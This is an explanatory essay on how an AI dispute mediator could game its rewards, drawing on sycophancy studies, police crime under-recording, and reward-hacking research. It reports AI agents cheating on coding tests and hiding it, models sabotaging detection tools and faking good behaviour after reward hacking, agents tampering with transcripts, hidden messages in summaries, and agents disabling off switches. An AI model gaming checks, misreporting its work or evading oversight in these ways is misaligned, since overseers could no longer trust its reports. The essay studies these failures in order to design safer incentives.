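This experiment had no real users. Its models are small and old by the standards of 2026, although the researchers found similar behaviour in models about three times as large. They also tried rewarding approval over up to ten steps, which is closer to the training that would teach a chatbot to prolong a quarrel. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, but the training was unstable, so the result is only weakly reassuring.

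On an estate of 400 flats, 2% would be eight households, perhaps those quickest to take offence. An AI mediator could send pointed messages to those eight and be tactful with everyone else. If the housing association read 50 of the mediator's messages at random, it would expect to find about one sent to these households, and might see nothing odd in it. The association would make better use of the same effort by comparing what the mediator writes to households that complain often with what it writes to the rest.

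### Flattery in newer models

In Anthropic's 2026 figures, an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall where people sought guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users challenged Claude more often in conversations about relationships, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when challenged (18% against 9%). These rates come from ordinary use, so they are not directly comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 51%, which came from posts chosen because the author was at fault.

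Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations in which users pushed back in these ways. It tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had also changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the improvement came from this training. It also has no information on what happened in people's relationships afterwards.

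*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits, the later Opus 5 averaged 1.77 for sycophancy and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Both scores are low, but an average over thousands of varied test conversations would not show whether the models flatter a few kinds of user much more than others.

The industry as a whole shows less sign of improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones from September 2026. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. This measure only covers economic decisions, so it could miss progress in how models handle quarrels.

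Test results can also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares models' ordinary apps with the programming interfaces that researchers often use for testing. One of its tests, which would suit a mediator well, presents 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each party's side. A mediator that assures both parties they are in the right cannot be judging the conflict on its merits. A housing association could run the same test with old disputes, through the app that residents use.

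### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few longer experiments. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The topics involved choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that flattery could do harm.

People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was about 0.4 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering AI than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering AI also became slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70). But they spent no less time with others, and flattery had no significant effect on how well understood they felt by other people.

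This is evidence that flattery can make people somewhat more inclined to rely on an AI, but not that it makes them worse at handling relationships without one. Only a comparison of people after they lost access to the AI could show that. Three weeks may also be too short for someone to lose the habit of talking to a neighbour.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. But when Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more flattering, a slightly smaller share of people wanted to use it again. The two results are compatible if people like some flattery but soon have enough. Ordinary chatbots may already flatter people about as much as they want, which would limit how much more flattering developers make them in pursuit of approval.

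### Can a chatbot help people make up?

Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral group, so they also allow a more hopeful reading. The disapproving chatbot may account for much of the difference in willingness to apologise, by making people more willing. If so, a frank chatbot can help people make up.

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot designed for couples' problems in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*. They randomly assigned 258 people to a single session with the chatbot or to a writing exercise in which they reconsidered a conflict. Thirteen of 14 measures improved, including relationship satisfaction and how partners communicated. But as *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* points out, both groups improved by similar amounts, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot helped more than the exercise. The chatbot may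 have worked about as well as an established exercise, or people may simply have felt better after spending time on the problem.

The Habermas Machine brought people's views closer together, but it had a written opinion from every member of the group. A chatbot that advises one person has only that person's account, though it can ask them how the other person would describe what happened. A mediator on the estate can also ask the neighbour directly.

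If frank advice helps people reconcile, an operator that relies on users' ratings could discard the chatbot that gives it. In the live chats, people gave lower ratings to the chatbot that left them readier to make amends, and were less inclined to return to it. A housing association choosing between two mediators would have the same problem if it only asked residents which one they liked. It could also ask each household, a month later, whether the neighbour had apologised or changed anything.

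## Unrecorded crimes and AI agents that hide failure

A mediator that earns a point per settlement gains from having more disputes. If a housing association instead judged its mediator on how few disputes were open, or on the share it settled, the mediator would have an incentive to leave some disputes unrecorded. A police force judged on how far crime has fallen has a similar incentive, and its own staff decide which crimes to record.

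### Crimes that never reached the record

HMIC, the police inspectorate, estimated in *Crime-recording* (2014) that forces in England and Wales failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or over 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences.

The inspectors examined a national sample of 6,880 reported crimes. They started from the police's logs of incoming reports, listened to calls, and decided whether the rules required a crime record. They selected reports by the label staff first gave them, so that a burglary later closed as a "suspicious incident" would stay in the sample. All the reports dated from before HMIC announced the inspection, so forces could not have improved their recording to prepare for it.

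The estimate may be slightly low because the logs covered only the routes by which 92% of recorded crimes arrive, and a smaller check suggested that recording was worse on other routes.

Police forces had correctly classified 96% of the crimes they did record, so anyone who audited only those files would have thought the police kept excellent records.

Police could also cancel a recorded crime if later evidence showed that it had not happened. HMIC reviewed 3,246 cancellations and found that 664 were wrong, including over 200 of rape records. In more than 800 cases, it found no evidence that anyone had told the victim about the cancellation, so the victim might have thought the police were still investigating.

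### Mistakes that ran one way

A committee of MPs concluded in 2014 that targets had given police an incentive to misrecord crime, and called the evidence "incontrovertible". But HMIC looked for deliberate manipulation and found little hard evidence. When it wrote to 20 people who had told the committee about improper pressure, the few who replied could not substantiate what they had said.

However, in an online survey, about a fifth of the officers and staff involved in recording crime said that in the previous six months they had felt pressure not to record a crime. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. In one force, an assistant chief constable emailed all staff to say that the numbers of crimes such as burglary and robbery were too high, and that they should investigate these reports before recording them. Some staff took this to mean that they needed to record only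 what they thought strictly necessary.

HMIC attributed about half of the missing records to poor supervision and 21% to ignorance of the rules. Most of the rest were missing because the police or the victim gave up, for example after unreturned calls or missed appointments.

HMIC checked almost 3,000 incidents in eight police forces and found no crimes recorded that the rules said to leave out. If ignorance of the rules fully explained the recording errors, there should have been many. The pattern is what we would expect if supervisors tolerated mistakes that made the figures look better, but it does not prove that targets caused the errors, because leaving a crime out also saves work. An operator could bias an AI mediator in the same way by investigating only the errors that lower its score.

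### Asking the victims

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which the police do not run, gave an independent measure of reported crime. Interviewers ask people at home about crimes they have suffered in the past year and, as the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains, whether they told the police. Statisticians can then estimate how many crimes people reported and compare this with how many the police recorded. If the survey estimate is that residents of a city reported 1,000 burglaries, and the police recorded 750, about a quarter are missing from police records.

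After a new recording standard took effect in 2002, police recorded about 90% of the crimes that the survey suggested they should have recorded. That share began to fall from 2007–08 and reached 71% by 2011–12. Between 2007–08 and 2012–13, recorded crime fell by 32% while crime in the survey fell by 19%, so part of the apparent fall in crime was probably a decline in recording. The share kept falling for a time after the Home Secretary abolished national targets in 2010, perhaps because some middle managers kept setting their own. It rose to 81% in 2013–14, when the police were under heavy public criticism.

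That happens to match HMIC's own estimate, but the survey comparison is only approximate. The police figures include crimes against businesses and children under 16, which the survey leaves out, so the comparison probably makes police recording look more complete than it was. Its great advantage is that it starts from the victims, so it can pick up reports that an officer at the front desk never wrote down, which an audit of police logs can't find.

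In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the police figures' accreditation as National Statistics. The police figures are still official statistics, but the Office for National Statistics bulletin *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) describes only the survey figures as accredited.

Recording has since improved a great deal. HMICFRS, the same inspectorate under a new name, reports in *How effectively do the police record crime?* that forces recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25 and missed about 285,000 crimes a year. The Office for Statistics Regulation warns in *What we found* that rule changes in 2023 make the latest inspections hard to compare with earlier ones. But recording had already reached 92.4% by the end of the 2021–22 inspections, and the regulator considers regular outside audits a key reason for the improvement.

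Some forces got worse. Sussex recorded 94.6% of reported crime in 2016 but only 85.6% in the 2021–22 round. The newer inspections also found that 2.3% of recorded crimes had been recorded unnecessarily, some of them just in case. Staff may have become more cautious after inspectors spent years criticising forces mainly for missing crimes.

### Coding tasks that honest work could not pass

AI agents can also hide a failure behind a report that is accurate but incomplete. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with a written specification and five automated tests of the code's output, one of which contradicted the specification. In a temperature task, for example, the specification called for the usual conversion, but one test required 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of 212°F.

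The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file. They also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, but no honest solution could pass them all. Ozer and Nti counted an attempt as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote code that passed the faulty test. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Attempts in which it cheated | Share of those in which it clearly explained the conflict |
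|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

The researchers had planned to test the first five models and added Kimi and Gemini later. The two Claude models told the user about the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of the attempts in which they cheated, although they recognised it in their reasoning in 95%. Two language models, one of them GPT-5.6, judged the reasoning and disclosure, but the cheating was directly visible in the code.

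In one attempt at the temperature task, GPT-5.6 wrote in its reasoning that its solution "feels like cheating". It told the user that the code preserved the tests' "calibration expectation" and that all five tests passed. The tests did pass, and a busy reader would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Asking the models beforehand would not have exposed this. Ozer and Nti also gave each model 200 hypothetical dilemmas about taking improper shortcuts at work. GPT-5.6 never chose the shortcut, and usually gave moral reasons when the researchers asked it to imagine having human impulses. If a mediator tells a housing association that it would never close a case early, that is weak evidence that it won't.

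In half of the attempts, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The warning reduced Kimi's cheating from 95% of attempts to 43%, and GPT-5.6's from 97% to 75%. It made little difference to how often DeepSeek and Qwen cheated, but when they did cheat, the risk of detection came up much more often in their reasoning.

These agents could not alter the record of their actions. Ozer and Nti compare them with the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. Investigators found faked actions in about 7% of those agents' transcripts, and at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

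### Confusion or dishonesty?

The instructions in the coding experiment named two goals without ranking them, so a human contractor might reasonably treat the client's tests as the best guide to what the client wanted. Ozer and Nti therefore ran 280 more attempts with all seven models, adding to the instructions that the specification took priority, that the agent should leave the faulty test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting such a conflict was acceptable.

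None of the agents cheated, and in 279 attempts they left the test failing and reported the problem. Under the same conditions but without the addition, the five models that cheated had done so 88% of the time.

This is good evidence that the agents were not determined to deceive anyone, since they did the task honestly once they knew which goal came first. But the ambiguity does not explain why so many kept quiet. An agent unsure which instruction takes priority can choose one and say so, as Kimi usually did. The ban on editing the tests was also clear, and Qwen and DeepSeek still broke it in 27 attempts.

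The added instruction changed several things at once, so it's unclear which one mattered. Ranking the goals may have been enough, or the agents may have needed to be told that an honest failure was acceptable. Operators also can't write such an instruction for a conflict they haven't foreseen. The two Claude models behaved well without it, so it's worth testing how a model handles unforeseen conflicts before deploying it.

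### Performance targets and the spread of cheating

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests something closer to the pressure that targets put on the police. It places agents in 40 simulated work situations in which meeting a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. The 12 models tested had violation rates from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine of them between 30% and 50%. The scenarios were designed to create such conflicts, so these rates shouldn't be expected in everyday work. But the wide range suggests that the violation rate depends heavily on the model.

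A model rewarded for cheating during training may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to be better behaved than it was.

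Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting was more effective. The model still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%, plausibly because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules.

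Anthropic chose tasks with known loopholes and told the model about them, so the study does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. But it raises the possibility that a mediator rewarded for closing cases too early would also become less honest when the association asked about its work. Anthropic's remedy might prevent this dishonesty, but the mediator would still close cases too early.

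### How a mediator could hide its failures

In an ordinary month on the estate, the mediator settles 15 of 20 disputes, or 75%. If the association judges the mediator on this percentage, the mediator can improve its score by discouraging the complaints that look hardest to settle. It might ask a resident who feels threatened for dates, photographs and a witness before opening a case, much as some police investigated reports before recording them as crimes. If four of the five unsettled disputes never become cases, the mediator's settlement rate rises to 15 of 16, or 94%.

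A mediator whose only reward is a point per settlement gains nothing by turning people away, but it can gain by closing cases without a real agreement. In the cat-bite dispute that Wei and colleagues simulated, a settlement got full marks even though it didn't specify who would pay what. Requiring both residents to confirm specific terms would help.

Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose the mediator marks a case as resolved when neither side has replied for two weeks. Some residents will have made peace, while others will have given up, moved away or become afraid of their neighbour. If 60 cases end with both households confirming an agreement and 40 end in silence, the monthly reports will show 100 resolved disputes. If the dispute continues in half of the silent cases, the true number is 80. The mediator could record all 40 as "outcome unknown", and the only drawback would be a lower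 score.

A mediator could also record a serious dispute as a minor one. HMICFRS found that police had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes involved in cases they closed as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person. Half of the unrecorded crimes were harassment. A mediator might similarly log months of intimidation as a "noise issue" and resolve the noise without addressing the intimidation.

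These are inferences from police practice and from experiments with other AI systems. Many of the misleading entries could be literally true, such as "no further contact" or "advice given", so reading the case files might not expose them. The association would learn more by asking a sample of households about their disputes, including some that had never contacted the mediator.

Hidden failures could also make manufactured disputes look like good work. With the Sunday message, the estate has 30 disputes in a month, ten more than usual, and the mediator settles 24 of them, or 80%. If five of the six unsettled disputes never appear in the record, the mediator's recorded success rate rises to 96%.

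The association can take an easy precaution from Ozer and Nti's experiment and tell the mediator that leaving a dispute unresolved is acceptable if it reports this honestly. But Ozer and Nti only instructed their agents and did not train them on the outcome. If the operator keeps rewarding settlements, the mediator may learn that honest reports of failure score badly, even if its instructions allow them.

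## Scoring rules that do not pay for manufactured disputes

If awarding a point per settlement rewards a mediator for provoking disputes, the housing association's easiest safeguard may be to score something else. We can compare the options by imagining four mediators that might work on a quieter estate, where 100 disputes arise in an ordinary year.

The honest mediator settles 80 of the 100 disputes. The provoking one stirs up 50 more and settles 125 of the 150. The preventing one puts effort into things like door closers, so only 70 disputes arise, and it settles 56. The concealing one records only 60 of the 100 disputes and settles 50 of those, while the 40 unrecorded disputes continue.

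| | Honest | Provoking | Preventing | Concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that arise | 100 | 150 | 70 | 100 |
| Disputes on record | 100 | 150 | 70 | 60 |
| Number settled | 80 | 125 | 56 | 50 |
| Share of recorded disputes settled | 80% | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Open at year's end, on record | 20 | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| Open at year's end, in truth | 20 | 25 | 14 | 50 |

Ranking the mediators by number of settlements puts the provoking one first, followed by the honest, preventing and concealing ones. Ranking them by the share settled puts the provoking and concealing mediators in a tie for first, with the honest and preventing ones tied below them. Both rules therefore favour provoking quarrels over honest work. The share settled adjusts for the size of the caseload, but the provoking mediator settled 45 of its 50 extra quarrels, and these easy cases raised its average.

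Ranking mediators by the number of open disputes on record, where fewer is better, puts the provoking mediator last but the concealing one first. Only ranking them by the true number of open disputes gives a sensible order: preventing, honest, provoking, concealing.

### Taking points back when a dispute starts

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper that provided a general solution to this problem.

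That paper is by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for better situations. A step from *s* to *s*′ then earns

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. On the estate, Φ could be minus the number of open disputes. If γ is 1, the mediator earns a point when a dispute ends and loses one when a dispute begins, whoever started it.

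Over *n* steps, the discounted rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)]

The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. The sum therefore shrinks to

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

which depends only on how things stand at the beginning and the end. Here is a quarrel on a peaceful estate, with γ set at 0.9:

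| Week | What happens | *F* | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A quarrel starts | 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9 | −0.90 |
| 1 | It stays open | 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | It ends | 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1 | 0.81 |

The total is zero, the same as the mediator would have earned by waiting. Under the same kind of reward, the StarCraft agents would have lost as much when an enemy's shield grew back as they had gained by damaging it.

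Training language models to reason has run into a similar problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warns that a model rewarded for each step of its reasoning may inflate its total score by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies is to reward the model with the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, which limits the total. In *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up step scores made a model more likely to write "thinking" steps and less likely to attempt a solution. Wei and colleagues also added up rewards turn by turn when training their mediator, so rewarding differences instead might be a sensible precaution.

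Adding potential-based reward to a bad score will not fix it. Ng and colleagues wanted to help agents learn faster without changing which behaviour was best. Klassen explains that, for a given starting situation, adding *F* shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so it can't change their order. If the association keeps awarding a point per settlement and adds *F*, a provoked quarrel is still worth a point, so *F* has to replace that point.

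### Charging for time spent in dispute

Used alone, *F* removes the gain from provoking a quarrel but does not deter it. It also gives the mediator no lasting reason to settle one. In the table, each extra week of quarrelling earns the mediator another 0.1 before discounting, and if the quarrel never ends, these gains eventually make up for the 0.9 it lost at the start.

A contract that stops at the end of the year does better, because unsettled disputes then lower the final total. But it still doesn't count quarrels that start and end within the year. A fifth mediator could provoke 50 quarrels and settle them all by December. Although 50 pairs of neighbours would have had a miserable few weeks, it would end the year with 20 open disputes, the same number as the honest mediator.

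The association can catch this by penalizing mediators for each week that a dispute stays open. Suppose a settled dispute lasts three weeks and an unsettled one lasts an average of 26 weeks before the year ends. The honest mediator's total is 80 × 3 + 20 × 26 = 760 dispute-weeks. The fifth mediator's is 910, because its 50 extra disputes add three weeks each. The provoking mediator has 1,025, the concealing one 1,450 and the preventing one 532.

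When the underlying score penalizes dispute-weeks, *F* becomes useful again as a supplement. It gives the mediator credit as soon as a dispute ends, so training doesn't have to connect the settlement with dispute-free weeks long afterwards.

Penalizing the mediator for disputes also gives it a reason to discourage justified complaints. If a resident's ceiling had leaked for a year from the flat above, the leak would not lower the mediator's score until the resident complained. Counting from the date the leak began would fix this in principle, but someone would have to find the unreported leaks. Like every rule that uses true figures, this one needs someone other than the mediator to collect them.

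### What would have happened without the mediator

Some disputes end without any help, and the mediator shouldn't get credit for those. Suppose that without a mediator, 100 disputes would arise in the year and residents would settle 60, leaving 40 open. Compared with this baseline, the preventing mediator reduces open disputes by 26, the honest one by 20 and the provoking one by 15, while the concealing one increases them by 10. Subtracting the same baseline from every result doesn't change the mediators' ranking, but it shows whether the estate is better off with a mediator at all.

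A baseline that the mediator can influence is more dangerous. Last year's figure is the obvious one to put in a contract. Suppose the association pays £100 for each dispute fewer than the year before. If disputes rise from 100 to 150 and fall back to 100, twice, the operator collects £5,000 each time and the estate is no better off. Charging the operator £100 for each additional dispute would remove this gain, because the total paid would then depend only on the first and last years' figures, as it does with potential-based rewards.

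Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed how agents can respond to badly chosen baselines. They wanted agents to finish a task without doing needless damage, and gave them a reward of

*r* − β*d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the current situation *s* has moved from the baseline *s*′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

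The agent had to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt was carrying sushi to a hungry customer. When the starting situation was the baseline, two of the three kinds of penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because it could not return once eaten. The third had no effect because it was already at its maximum whatever the agent did. A mediator scored by comparison with a calm first day might similarly discourage residents from forming a tenants' association that would bring complaints against the landlord.

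Krakovna and colleagues then compared the current situation with one where the agent had never done anything. This stopped it from interfering with the sushi. In another task, however, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it would break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a deviation. A mediator could do the same by ending a feud, collecting its point and letting the feud restart. The association would not want to penalise peace, but counting only losses may not prevent this behaviour, since some penalties of that kind still produced it in the experiments.

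The best results came from resetting the baseline at each step, which meant comparing the consequences of the agent's latest action, including delayed ones, with those of doing nothing at that moment. The Sunday message should be judged the same way, by comparing how many complaints would follow over the next few weeks if the mediator sent it with how many would follow if it didn't.

Even this baseline has a flaw that matters for dependence. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. Switching off a mediator is similarly harmful once residents have forgotten how to settle quarrels. In the earlier example, residents settled eight quarrels in ten with a mediator, three after losing it, and five if they had never had one.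 The mediator really adds three settlements, but a comparison with switching it off today credits it with five, and that credit grows as the mediator makes residents less able to settle quarrels themselves.

The penalty should also grow with the damage. One measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested gave the maximum penalty for anything irreversible, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. So when the agent had to move a box that it could never put back exactly as before, it took the shortest route and shoved the box into a corner. Their preferred measure was the average reduction in the agent's ability to reach other situations, which gave larger penalties for more damage. A fixed penalty for provoking quarrels would have the same flaw as the first measure, because a mediator that had already provoked one would face no further penalty for provoking another.

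The experiments took place in tiny grid worlds, where the researchers used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. They also measured how easily the agent could get from every situation to every other, which is impractical in much larger environments. In a further test, some versions of the agent learned to disable their own off switch when the baseline was a world in which they had never acted.

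### Removing the gain from a changed caseload

An operator could instead train the mediator so that causing quarrels does not raise its score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their examples include people's political beliefs. Neighbours' feelings about one another would also qualify.

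A path-specific objective rewards an action for its effects, except those that pass through the delicate part. The training procedure calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action, so the agent's reward does not depend on what the agent does to that part.

On the original estate, the Sunday message brings in ten more disputes a month and nine more points. Suppose the procedure treats the number of disputes as delicate, with sending no message as the default. It scores the mediator as if there had been the usual 20 disputes whether or not the message is sent, so the message earns nothing. Door closers would have lowered the mediator's score by about four points, but now they don't affect it. Because the mediator gains nothing by preventing disputes, the association would have to reward prevention separately or order the door closers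 itself.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tried the method on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent rewarded as if the person had stayed on the path takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. Similarly, a mediator trained this way would still deal with a quarrel it hadn't planned.

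The second test used the news-site simulation in which Krueger and colleagues' context swapping had failed. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate and changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy. Readers' interests then changed more slowly, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. With context swapping, interests changed more slowly at first but had changed more by the end.

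An operator could use this idea without building a full causal model by comparing versions of its mediator on the same set of past disputes. A version that provokes quarrels would have no advantage, because no version can add disputes to the set.

Readers' interests still changed after the incentive was removed, and they changed even when the recommender chose articles at random. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning unlikely to be harmed by accident. Relations between neighbours may not be stable, because one tactless message can start a quarrel.

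The full method also needs a model of what causes what on the estate. Experiments alone cannot establish the effects the method has to separate beyond a single step. The operator would need to observe or estimate how residents feel, and someone would have to decide which parts of their lives count as delicate.

### Judging a message before its results are in

A less selective approach is to stop the mediator from learning from any later consequences. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", does this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, contrast it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to a high total of present and future rewards. MONA favours the action *a* with the highest value of

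*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on, made without seeing what happens. The learner doesn't optimize for later rewards itself, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

On the estate, a reviewer would read each message and score how useful it seemed. If the message later caused a quarrel and then a settlement, neither would change that score. The mediator could still learn to plan ahead, provided the reviewer could see why a step would help. For example, it could learn to ask for a photograph of a damaged fence before proposing who should pay.

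In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, which closely parallels a mediator filling its caseload with quarrels it can easily settle. This earned a high total reward, but the code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the model earned less reward and wrote better code. Both methods gave the same reward at each step, but MONA did not credit the model's choice of easy tests for its later success in the coding step.

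The overseer must not base its approval on results. In a second test, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on them using only the summary. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a fixed copy of a model made the decision, the agent learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. A reviewer who raised the scores of messages after seeing that they had led to settlements would restore the incentive that MONA is meant to remove. So would an operator that trained ten versions with MONA and kept the one with the most settlements.

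Good approval may be hard to produce. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined a third test, in which an agent can score twice by blocking a camera. In the data released with the original work, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned estimate, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run was very short, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval would keep a capable agent from cheating.

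MONA also doesn't prevent an AI from being rewarded for a single action that reviewers wrongly approve. A reviewer who found the Sunday message considerate would reward it immediately, so the AI wouldn't need to plan ahead to earn the reward. The association could teach reviewers that such messages tend to produce complaints, but only if it already knew this.

Another drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move in the board game Go that baffled experts until it helped DeepMind's program AlphaGo win. For quarrels about bins, the loss would probably be small, because the residents could perhaps do without a strategy that no experienced human mediator understands.

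### Why no proxy is safe for every policy

All these methods leave the designers with a proxy, something they can measure in place of what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is impossible to game. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected total of true reward that a policy π earns, and *J*₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ for which

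*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In other words, the proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one.

In the example of the four mediators, suppose the association cares about the true number of open disputes, and a proxy gives a mediator one point if fewer than 30 disputes are open and zero otherwise. The honest, provoking and preventing mediators each get a point, and the concealing one gets zero. The proxy ignores some differences between the mediators, but it never ranks any two in the wrong order, so it is unhackable if these four policies are the only options.

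The proxy becomes hackable if we add a mediator that chooses at random, at the start of the year, whether to prevent disputes (80% probability) or conceal them (20%). This mixture leaves an average of 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 50 = 21.2 disputes open, fewer than the provoking mediator's 25. But its average score is 0.8, lower than the provoking mediator's 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies includes some policy and every small variation on it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats them all as equally good. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid this problem, because that set still includes small variations.

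Earlier work found that other unhackable proxies always exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the different policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. A policy's visit counts are how often it can expect to take each action in each situation, with later visits discounted.

Such proxies may still be hard to choose. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is safe. But if the reward covers only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

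The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it misorders any two policies, even if the difference is tiny or training would never find either of them. Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

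Whether a score counts as hackable then depends on the reference. Suppose that both scores meet the correlation requirement and the reference is having no mediator, which leaves 40 disputes open. Scoring mediators by recorded open disputes selects the concealing mediator, which leaves 50 open, so that score is hackable. Scoring them by settlements selects the provoking mediator, which leaves 25 open, so that score does not count as hackable. An association that wanted to rule out provocation would have to use the honest mediator as its reference.

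Better simulation won't fully solve the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for simulated environments. If the range of policies is wide enough, an imperfect simulation will rank some of them in the wrong order, apart from a few degenerate cases. Both the step-by-step baseline and the path-specific objective depend on predicting what residents would have done, so an agent could exploit errors in those predictions too. However, the paper finds that a weaker guarantee holds if the agent plans only a short way ahead.

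Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the possible policies, limit how hard they optimise, or use methods that don't optimise a reward. The association could restrict the policies by forbidding the mediator to ask about grievances that residents haven't raised. This would end the Sunday message, but also check-ins that might help someone too frightened to complain. To limit optimisation, the operator could stop training when an independent measure stops improving, as the win rate did in the StarCraft battles. It could also train the mediator without a reward to optimise, by having it imitate good human mediators, though this may reproduce their faults.

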